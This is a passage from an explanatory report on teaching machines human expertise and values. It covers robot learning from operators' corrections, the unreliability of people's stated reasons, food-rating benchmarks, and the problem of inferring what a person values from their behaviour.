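The operator decides when to take over, usually because the robot is stuck or heading for a position it can't get out of. They move the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob they can push and twist in any direction, and then let go so the robot can continue. They may do this several times in one attempt. The system records the camera images, the state of the arm and the action at every step.

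HIL-SERL keeps two collections of data. One contains the demonstrations and the operator's corrections, and the other contains everything that happened during practice, including the corrections. Each training step draws half its examples from each collection, so corrections have a large influence even when they are rare. If the operator was in control for 10% of the practice, for example, about 55% of the examples show a person's actions.

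The system doesn't simply copy these actions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from a reward. The detector gives a reward of 1 when the card is in and 0 otherwise, and the system learns to estimate the value of each action:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the next action

Because γ is slightly less than 1, an earlier success is worth more. If γ were 0.99, an action 50 steps before success would be worth 0.61, and one 100 steps before would be worth 0.37. The robot can therefore learn to prefer its own quick method over the operator's slower one.

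Luo and colleagues found that brief, specific corrections worked best. If the operator repeatedly takes over for long periods and finishes the task, the system overestimates how well things are going and training can become unstable. Operators stepped in often at first and then less and less, until the robot no longer needed them.

For comparison, the researchers used HG-DAgger to train a system that only copied people's actions, giving it the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. Takeovers were impractical on the last two tasks in the table, so the comparison system copied 50 demonstrations of whipping a Jenga block out of its tower and 200 of flipping an object in a pan.

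| Task | Training time for HIL-SERL | Success, copying only | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, copying only | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
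| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Across all twelve tasks, copying succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers trained the robot on each task separately, and in several tasks it started with the part already in its gripper. The results are impressive for narrow skills, but they don't show that a robot could fit a belt to a machine it had never practised on.

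### Recording force as well as movement

A camera can show where a hand went but not how hard it pressed. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this missing information matters. The team trained a robot on 150 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In one, it had to slide its fingers under a book on a shelf, tip the book up and push it against the wall until it stood by itself. In the other, it had to stretch a thin belt over two pulleys. The original system, which used a camera and the arm's position, succeeded in 40% of book trials and 20% of belt trials.

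The researchers then attached a handle and a force sensor to the end of the arm. The operator held the handle and nudged the robot while it kept moving, pressing a key to mark the start and end of each correction. Through the handle, the operator could feel how the original system was moving the arm, which would have been impossible if they had taken over completely. The researchers used 50 corrected attempts at each task to train a small second network, which learned to adjust the original system's movements 50 times a second. It also learned how much force to apply.

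With this addition, the robot succeeded in 100% of trials with the books and 70% with the belt. The best versions that ignored force scored 45 percentage points lower on the books and 20 points lower on the belt. One version without force reached the last stage of the book task in 70% of trials but left the books standing in only 35%. With force information, the robot learned to push hard enough at the end. It also learned to find a pulley's slot when the camera couldn't see it properly, by moving along the pulley after its finger touched the top.

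This is some of the best evidence that part of a person's somatic skill can pass to a machine. The operators did not have to state how hard to push. As with Fuchs and the photographs, the original record left out a clue that people were using. Each version had only 20 trials, but the 45-point gap represents nine trials, which is unlikely to be chance.

When the operator took over completely instead of nudging the robot, success fell by 45 points on the book task and 30 on the belt task, and the robot sometimes made large, jerky movements. Taking over is disruptive because the operator can't instantly reproduce the force the robot was applying.

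The same corrections helped little or did harm when the researchers trained on them in other ways. Retraining the original system on the old and new data together made almost no difference, probably because the corrections were too small a share of the data. Fine-tuning it on the corrections alone lowered success by an average of 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt. The method also needs a robot that already succeeds some of the time, and Xu and colleagues recommend a success rate of at least 10–20% before correction begins.

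### When the takeover is a poor demonstration

Most of the robots above have simple grippers. A robotic hand with separate fingers is much harder to correct, because the operator has to control the arm and all the fingers at once. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system for this. The operator wears a motion-capture glove and holds a cube that a camera tracks. Pressing a key gives the operator control of the arm and hand together. The arm follows only the cube's movement after the key press, so it doesn't jump if the operator's hand was in a different place from the robot's.

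The robot had to pull a tissue out of a packet and lift a soft toy. After training on 30 demonstrations of each task, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials with the tissue and none with the toy. The researchers then added ten recordings per task in each of three rounds, either further demonstrations or attempts that a person had corrected.

Corrections are only a small part of the data, so DexHiL gives them extra weight. The weight for each kind of data is its target share divided by its actual share, and the target for corrections is half. If corrections made up 10% of the data, each would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and everything else would get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. DexHiL also keeps only the part of each corrected attempt from the last human takeover onwards, because the robot's actions just before a takeover are usually mistakes.

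| Data added in each round | Tissue, after three rounds | Soft toy, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | 15 of 20 (75%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Corrections without extra weight | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Corrections with extra weight (DexHiL) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The differences on the tissue task could easily be due to chance with so few trials. The evidence that weighting helps is stronger for the toy, where a gap of 13 successes to 4 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Without the extra weight, corrections on the toy did no better than ordinary demonstrations and may have done worse. Corrections did save time, because each took about 3 seconds compared with 10 for a demonstration. The researchers put total human labour over the three rounds at 13 minutes with corrections, compared with 20 with demonstrations.

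DexHiL is based on the assumption that what people do after taking over is worth copying. *ROVE* (2026), a study from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG and several universities, challenges this assumption for humanoid robots. A supervisor pauses the robot when they judge that it is about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual reality headset and motion-capture equipment, then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control of its whole body. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back while they got used to the position. They also had no sense of touch or force, which provide much of the information that guides people's own hands. A doctor percussing a chest this way, for example, could not feel the resistance under her finger.

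A robot that copies such a takeover learns the hesitation along with the skill. The researchers tested this with two tasks, erasing marks from a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. A robot trained to copy all the operators' corrections, as in HG-DAgger, often hesitated and did worse on both tasks than a robot trained on demonstrations alone.

ROVE separates each takeover into an adaptation period, when the operator is getting oriented, and a recovery period, when they make progress. A second model estimates how promising each moment is. ROVE gives this model a large penalty at the end of the adaptation period so that it doesn't treat the fumbling as part of a good recovery. ROVE also makes the estimates optimistic by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. If operators sometimes recover quickly from a position and sometimes slowly, its estimated value stays close to that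 of a quick recovery. The robot then learns to favour actions that improved its prospects, whether it or the operator took them.

Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster. In one version of the whiteboard experiment, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%. These tests had only 20 or 30 trials each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the poor results from copying suggest that recordings of an expert don't always capture the expert's skill. Some of what they capture may just reflect how awkward the controls were.

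### What the person supplied and what practice added

When a robot learns from demonstrations, corrections and practice together, it is hard to tell how much of its skill came from the person. Luo and colleagues examined this with HIL-SERL, which learns from all three. On three tasks, they removed the corrections and gave it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. It still flipped the object in the pan every time, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard panel. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed at all three tasks.

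Corrections therefore took the robot from never fitting the panel to always fitting it. As with the doctor's question, practice can't reinforce a success that never happens. The person contributed less to flipping. Copying succeeded about as often after 20 demonstrations as after 200 (47% and 46%), and the remaining improvement came from practice.

Practice also produced behaviour that the operators may not have demonstrated. When the researchers forced the gripper open mid-task, the robot picked up the part again and continued. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the robot's own exploration during training. Exploration probably also explains much of the robot's extra speed, since training a system to copy people doesn't reward it for being faster than they are.

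Physical Intelligence's model π\*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many different robots, then on further demonstrations of each task. The robot then made its own attempts, and people recorded whether each one succeeded. During some attempts, an operator stepped in to correct the robot.

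A second model learned to predict how long the robot would need to finish the task from any point. Suppose it predicts that making an espresso will take another 60 seconds, and one second later predicts 55. The robot is now four seconds ahead of the first prediction, so its last action is labelled "positive". Actions that don't gain enough time are labelled "negative". The main model trains on both kinds, with the label as part of its input, and the researchers set that label to "positive" when the robot is in use. They also label all human corrections positive, on the assumption that the corrections are good actions, which *ROVE* found unsafe to assume for humanoids.

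Training on this experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues think that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it wouldn't have tried. They point out that a person taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts can't give consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The robot has to refine those details through practice.

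Two of their experiments involved no corrections. In the first, robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, and the number of successful folds per hour rose by about 50%. In the second, the researchers laid out a shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it collar down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it collar up 97% of the time.

In the collar experiment, the only new thing people did was judge whether each finished fold was acceptable. This kind of approval signal worked badly for the doctor's question, but it worked here because the robot had already learned to fold shirts from demonstrations and because "collar up" is easy to check. In all these studies, people also decided what counted as success. Practice would probably help a robot less with a skill such as massage, where only the person on the table can tell whether the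 pressure is right.

The success rates also don't measure all the work people did. For π\*0.6, people judged the attempts, made corrections and put things back in place for the next attempt. Other researchers have tried to automate each of these jobs.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots that learn in these ways have begun to do useful work outside the laboratory. Amin and colleagues reported in November 2025 that π\*0.6 had run without interruption for 13 hours making espresso and for over two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. It had also assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. Its success rate was about 90% or higher on every task except folding varied laundry.

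Robots may also depend on their surroundings looking as they did in training. *Semantics-to-Contact* (November 2026) notes that earlier systems using human corrections, including HIL-SERL, did not explicitly deal with changes in what the cameras see. They also had to learn each task as a whole instead of splitting it into stages.

*ReF-HIL* (September 2026) tested a new way to get more from each correction. Its five tasks included precision assembly and handling soft objects. The operator corrected the robot with a SpaceMouse, and training on each task began with 20 successful human demonstrations, about as many as Luo and colleagues had used two years earlier.

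## Can an expert's intuition be learned when the expert cannot explain it?

An expert who makes a judgement may leave only a verdict, whereas someone who guides a robot's arm leaves a record of how they moved it. Suppose a doctor glances at a patient, feels that something is wrong and orders a scan. To teach a model this judgement, developers can ask for her reasons, or they can collect many of her decisions and train the model to identify the cues she responded to. Asking is quicker, but people's reasons are less reliable than they sound, and adding them to a model can make it less accurate.

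### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot tell what influenced their own judgements. In one study, 52 passers-by at a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked directly.

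Another study suggests where the reasons people give for their judgements come from. Women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four points and estimated how much each detail had influenced them. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how details like these would affect their own judgement.

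| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real influences | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For three of the four judgements, the readers' reports of what had influenced them were inaccurate but closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they look for a plausible cause, as an outsider would, instead of remembering how they decided. The readers were right about intelligence because most people know what is supposed to count as a sign of it.

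Experts seem somewhat better at reporting how they make judgements. Researchers asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each piece of information, then calculated the weights that best predicted their actual judgements. The two sets of weights differed seriously, but almost all the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were remembering what their training had taught them to do. One way to check would be to ask a stockbroker about her own weights and about a colleague's. If both answers predict her decisions equally well, asking her has revealed only the standard method. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, that would also explain why the specialists consulted for expert systems could recite textbook rules that didn't reproduce their own decisions.

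Experts are especially likely to leave some influences on their judgement out of their accounts. People have few words for posture or tone of voice, and they rarely mention things that didn't happen. A doctor may worry because a patient doesn't complain about an obviously painful knee, but later remember only the swelling. A delay before the expert explains the judgement probably makes this worse, because people forget what they noticed and fall back on stock explanations.

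This evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were bad at predicting which those were. Some shoppers may have denied that position mattered to avoid looking silly, and critics have disputed the statistics in the study of the job applicant. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are valuable when combined with other data. An expert's reasons therefore seem worth collecting, but developers should check whether they predict what she does.

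### A rule for sexing chicks

Experts' intuitions can also be easier to explain than the experts think. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch, to avoid paying to feed the males. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and just "see" that it is male or female. They can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second.

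Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, put part of this skill into words. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in 18 pictures of chicks' genitals. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. Comparing the bumps, the researchers noticed that the males' bulged outwards, while the females' were flat or curved inwards. They showed Carlson a sketch of this difference, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

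The researchers then wrote an instruction sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for. Before reading it, novices got an average of 60.5% of the pictures right. After about a minute with the sheet, they got 84%, while novices who retook the test without it didn't improve. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures, many of which showed rare and difficult types. The novices' mistakes also became more like the professionals'. The correlation between novices' and professionals' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

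None of the professionals remembered anyone showing them a diagram like this. They had learned by sexing live chicks while an expert checked their work. The rule was therefore tacit for most of them, even though an analyst could write it down using 18 pictures and an expert's help.

A minute of instruction doesn't make someone a professional sexer, though. Biederman and Shiffrar derived the rule from the same pictures they used in the test, so it might work less well on new ones. They also tested only the visual part of the skill. A sexer has to hold the chick and expose the bump with gentle, firm pressure, and can vary that pressure to make an ambiguous bump expand and contract. This sensitive touch is hard to teach with a diagram.

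The professionals estimated needing about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, but over three years on average to reach their best. Much of the extra time went on learning rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers recognise chicks that don't clearly fit the rule by matching them to types they have seen before. If so, the rule covers most chicks, but the last few percentage points of accuracy depend on remembering many examples. The researchers suggested that an album of rare types would speed up this learning, which would again be teaching by example.

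### Guidance from tutors' replies

Carlson could point to the right place, but the researchers had to identify the shape. A language model might be able to do this kind of analysis on a much larger scale. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested the idea on maths tutoring, using an existing collection of online conversations between tutors and young schoolchildren. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. In one, Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the child answers that he has 10 left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point, while the expert suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

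Earlier researchers produced the experts' account of their method by interviewing four expert tutors and turning their answers into three steps. The tutor works out what type of error the child has made, picks a strategy from a list, and identifies the intention behind that strategy. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own account of how experts think, either from 320 of the excerpts or from its existing training alone. They put the excerpts in the prompt, without fine-tuning the model, and GPT-4o wrote its guidance in ordinary English.

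The researchers had GPT-4o use the guidance to reply to 122 mistakes it hadn't seen before. They also had 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths reply to five mistakes each. Most of these people first read one version of the guidance. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's score for the same mistake.

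| Guidance | GPT-4o's improvement over no guidance | Gap between novices and experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' stated method | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the excerpts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written from the excerpts, in exactly three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written from the excerpts, in any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

When the number of steps was not fixed, GPT-4o did 0.246 points better with the guidance from experts' replies than with the experts' stated method. The guidance also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the stated method did. The remaining gap of −0.09 is too uncertain to show that the novices had matched the experts. Over half of GPT-4o's improvement didn't depend on the excerpts, since guidance produced without them still improved its performance by 0.43 points. When the researchers required exactly three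 steps, the guidance no longer did significantly better than the experts' method, so its form mattered as well as its source.

GPT-4o's guidance outperformed the experts' method mainly on caring. For the novices, the advantage was 0.818 points on caring and was not significant on usefulness. GPT-4o's guidance told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and to end with encouragement, whereas the experts' method listed encouragement as only one of many possible strategies. With GPT-4o's guidance, about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try".

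General teaching advice from two American colleges produced replies that scored about as well overall as those based on the tutoring excerpts, and were at least as caring. The excerpt-based replies were more useful, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but they weren't significantly more useful than replies based on the experts' stated method. Most of what the experts' method lacked was therefore available in ordinary teaching advice, so it can be put into words. The experiment doesn't show that the model found knowledge that no expert could have stated. It does show that a model can write better guidance from examples than researchers got from interviews, which could be valuable to an organisation whose experts are about to retire.

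The scoring is another reason for caution, because it may miss some of what makes an expert's reply good. GPT-4o's replies without any guidance scored about the same as the experts', and its replies with the best guidance scored 0.675 points higher. To check the scores, Cho and colleagues had eight maths tutors with an average of 35 months' experience score a total of 40 replies without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between the tutors' scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results for GPT-4o's replies held when a different company's model did the scoring, and when newer Claude models carried out the whole process. An older, weaker Claude model did not benefit from the guidance. The researchers did not measure whether any of the replies helped children learn.

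### When stated criteria made predictions worse

A more direct test is whether an expert's stated criteria help a model predict her judgements. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers later asked them about their backgrounds, their criteria for each quality and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to predict the exact score each expert had given.

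One method was model editing, which changes a model to add a particular piece of knowledge while preserving most of the rest. The researchers edited the model using a few of an expert's scores and a description of her background. They then tried adding what she had said about her judgement.

| Information used in editing | Average accuracy | Experts whose accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 29.4% | – |
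| Background and criteria | 26.3% | 7 of 9 |
| Background, criteria and reasons | 24.3% | 7 of 9 |

The criteria improved accuracy for only one expert, by 2 points, and lowered it by 13 points for another. Fine-tuning the model on each expert's scores roughly doubled its average accuracy, from 16.1% with only a task description to 33.3%. For these experts, examples of their scoring were more useful than explanations of it.

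Lin and colleagues warn that the experts wrote their criteria after the original scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected the delay to make them less accurate. Reasons for individual choices did help the AI judges trained on *HelpSteer3*, so the problem here may be the delay or the editing method rather than explanations in general. Lin and colleagues also tested only one small model and one way of editing it. A stronger model that could read the criteria as ordinary instructions might use them better.

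When the experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, so the edited model's 33.3% accuracy was close to the experts' own consistency. But the model's errors were larger. It was wrong by at least two points in 42% of its predictions, while the experts' new scores were never more than one point from their old ones.

The model's accuracy also depended on the criterion it was judging. Average accuracy across different amounts of editing was 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. A reader can judge technical validity mostly from the proposal, but judging innovativeness requires knowing what else exists and deciding which differences matter, much as a scientist does when choosing a research idea. An expert's scores can't teach a model facts about the market that are in neither the proposal nor the scores.

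### An average palate

Taste is an embodied judgement that people can record without explaining. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods in 24 categories. Untrained tasters rated, among other things, how similar each food was to the meat or dairy product it imitated. Agreement between individual tasters was only 0.077, barely above chance, but the ranking of foods by average rating was quite stable. Its split-half reliability, which measures how well the rankings from two halves of the panel match, was 0.825.

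This can happen because individual differences partly cancel out. A rating can be thought of as the food's average score among all possible tasters plus a personal deviation. The deviations may be much bigger than the differences between foods, but if some are positive and others negative, they shrink when researchers average many ratings. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent ratings has a reliability of:

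kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) had 8,382 people look at photographs of food and rate how good its taste, smell, texture and sound were likely to be. One person's taste rating had a reliability of 0.169. Each picture had about 21.4 usable ratings, so the average taste rating had a reliability of (21.4 × 0.169) / (1 + 20.4 × 0.169), or 0.81. Across the four senses, reliability rose from 0.10–0.19 for one person's rating to 0.70–0.83 for the average.

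Averaging across tasters doesn't remove a preference that most of them share. If nearly everyone on a panel is used to sweetened yogurt, the average will favour sweetness. Averaging removes careless mistakes, but it also removes real differences in taste, so a reliable average may not describe anybody's palate.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of two foods in a category the panel had rated as more similar to the animal product. The models could use ingredients, nutritional information and photographs, but couldn't taste the foods. On pairs that the same tasters had rated, the best model was right 66.1% of the time, about the same as the median taster at 65.0%. On all the pairs, the best model scored 68.3%. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers put the ceiling at about 82.5%.

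The best model combined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simpler model trained on the panel's ratings. Gemini alone scored 65.4% without training on the ratings, and the simpler model scored 61.0%. Most of the performance therefore came from a general model, which had presumably learned about food from people's writing and photographs. Hiding the brands made almost no difference. Matching one taster is also a modest achievement when tasters agree so little, and the best model was only about as accurate as the average of two tasters.

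Knowing how individual molecules taste didn't help much either. The researchers tried three chemical models that classified molecules by taste, such as sweet or bitter, with 84% to 90% accuracy. All three models were about equally useful for ranking whole foods. This makes sense, because a burger's resemblance to beef depends on its texture and on how its flavours combine.

Ishraq and colleagues trained a model directly on people's ratings of the photographs. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.25 for the best of the models they hadn't trained. Some of those other models made smaller errors on average, but by giving nearly every food a middling score, which can make a model look accurate even when it can barely tell foods apart.

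These methods suit a company that wants to know what most customers will think of its cheese. They are less suited to capturing the palate of one master cheesemaker, because averaging her ratings with other people's would remove what is distinctive about them. Developers could instead average her own repeated ratings of the same cheese. This would reduce the effect of moment-to-moment variation, but it would take a lot of her time and wouldn't help if her standards were gradually changing.

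### Reactions that come before words

Since experts' explanations are unreliable and each verdict conveys little information, developers might try to record experts' quick reactions instead, such as where they look or how their brains respond. The body sometimes shows things that people don't report. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then repeated it. Those who had a weak reason for continuing showed smaller skin responses to the shocks and learned better than those who had a good reason, but they didn't report significantly less pain. In five studies of this general kind with available figures, the correlation between what people reported and how they behaved was close to zero.

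Brain activity can also be quite specific. Ishraq and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which pictures of foods with different tastes produced different activity in the part of the brain that handles taste. Such results show that brain activity contains information that could be recorded, but they don't show whether a model learns better from it.

Recording an expert's gaze would probably help most when the difficulty is knowing where to look. An eye tracker could have replaced Carlson's circles on the pictures by showing that he looked at the bump. But it would have supplied only half of the instruction sheet, because the novices also needed to know that they were looking for a bulge. It also wouldn't have recorded the pressure of his thumbs.

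Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a response that occurs when someone notices a mistake. A system could treat this as an involuntary thumbs down, which might be useful when an expert is watching a robot and has no time to comment. But the signal would be noisy. If half of the robot's actions are mistakes and a detector identifies the expert's reaction correctly 80% of the time, each reaction conveys about 0.28 bits, so nearly four are needed to match the information in one clear yes or no. As with any approval signal, developers would also have to guess what was wrong.

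### Many rules for the same decisions

Even a perfect record of an expert's decisions may not reveal how she makes them. Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice* that many different models fit any finite set of observations of an expert. Suppose a doctor's decision to order a scan depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a patient. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible kinds of patient, and a complete rule must give an answer for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each observed decision about a new kind of patient eliminates half of the remaining rules. After 1,000 kinds, 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, still fit every observed decision and differ only in their answers for the other 24 kinds.

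A learner therefore has to assume that some rules are more likely than others. Language models get such assumptions from the text they have read. These assumptions help when an expert's rule resembles something people often write about, which may be why GPT-4o could write decent tutoring guidance without seeing any tutors. But they could also lead a model towards the conventional explanation when the expert is doing something else. The outsiders in the job applicant study were in a similar position, and their guesses were excellent for intelligence but useless for likeability. Developers trying to infer people's values from their choices face the same difficulty.

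In chick sexing, for example, most novices assumed that a prominent bump meant a male. Males' bumps are usually larger, but this assumption led novices to misjudge males with small bumps and females with large ones. Examples limited to males with large, bulging bumps and females with small, flat ones would not have shown a learner whether the experts were judging by size or by shape.

The learner needed an expert's verdict on a chick for which the two rules gave different answers. More examples of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Similarly, if the doctor has only ever scanned older patients with dull-sounding chests, another such patient adds nothing, but her decision about a 30-year-old whose chest also sounded dull would show whether age mattered.

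The results from Lin and colleagues also suggest that the choice of examples matters. Editing their model with a single scored proposal raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8.0 points, depending on the proposal. Average accuracy peaked after six proposals, and adding more didn't consistently improve it. The examples that helped also varied a great deal between experts, so developers can't use one set for everybody. They may need the expert's help to find the cases that separate one rule from another, and a doctor who can't explain her decisions may still remember which patients made her hesitate.

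## Can people's values be captured in training data?

Someone who wants to learn an expert's rule can look for cases where rival rules would lead to different decisions. This works less well for values, because people sometimes act against their own. A doctor who believes in honesty may tell a comforting lie at the end of a long day, and a record of her behaviour won't show that the lie was a mistake.

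### Preferences, verdicts and values

Suppose the man with the cough writes again to say he is frightened and wants to hear it's nothing. One draft reply says it is almost certainly nothing. Another says nobody can tell from a message and asks him to come in. The doctor picks the second, which shows that she prefers that answer. If asked whether sending the first would be wrong, she might say yes, which is a moral verdict on this case. A value is whatever explains her verdicts across many cases. Several values fit both her choice and her verdict, but they lead to different decisions about the next patient.

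| Value that would explain her choice | What it favours when another patient asks not to hear his test results |
|---|---|
| Patients should know the truth | Telling him anyway |
| Patients should decide for themselves | Respecting his request |
| Doctors should never miss a treatable illness | Telling him only if he needs treatment |
| Doctors should protect themselves from blame | Getting his request in writing |

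People usually guess the reasons for each other's choices without noticing. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume she liked the small classes, and it doesn't occur to us that she might have preferred Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model, by contrast, treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

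### Telling a wish from a mistake

A doctor orders fewer scans late on Friday afternoons. She may care about Friday's patients as much as Monday's but make mistakes when she is tired, or she may care more about getting home and be doing exactly what she wants. An AI system meant to help her should remind her about scans in the first case and help her finish early in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that no amount of observing her behaviour could show which explanation is true.

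They described a person as a combination of two things. A reward function R scores every action in every situation according to what the person wants, and a planner p turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

π = p(R)

Suppose a doctor scans every patient whose chest sounds dull and nobody whose chest sounds clear. At least three explanations fit these choices, just as several pairs of numbers multiply to 12, such as 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

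| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To scan dull chests and spare clear ones | Picks the action with the highest score |
| To spare dull chests and scan clear ones | Picks the action with the lowest score |
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | Follows the same habits whatever she wants |

All three predict the same decision for every patient. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help.

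The last two explanations are absurd, but the paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the doctor's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The third explanation needs only that program and an instruction to ignore what she wants, so it is almost as short as possible. The second is the first with two minus signs added, so it is barely longer than the first.

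A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this last step but didn't prove it.

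Without further assumptions, the possible harm is large. Regret is the value the system loses compared with acting perfectly. Whatever the system does, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they value. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely hand can beat hers. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, but a person's brain has no labelled variables to read.

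The result correctly shows that observers need assumptions, but it doesn't show that good ones are hard to find. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. One such assumption, reward-rational choice, is that people pick higher-scoring options more often. This rules out the last two explanations, but it wrongly treats the tired doctor's regular Friday habit as something she wants.

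Language models may have picked up many of people's shared assumptions from text, which is full of remarks like "I was tired and should have checked". But a developer who relies on such remarks assumes that people are right about their own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of questions.

### Asking about the reason

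A system can also ask people why they prefer one option to another. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses the example of someone choosing between two mushrooms. If she says she chose one for its colour and shape, she also implies that she may not care about its weight. Her choice alone would leave open whether colour, shape or weight mattered to her.

Wojtowicz and colleagues studied this kind of question using moral dilemmas. They had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many dilemmas, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy, social harmony and tradition. In the experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about what it revealed and could confirm each guess, remove it or change its strength.

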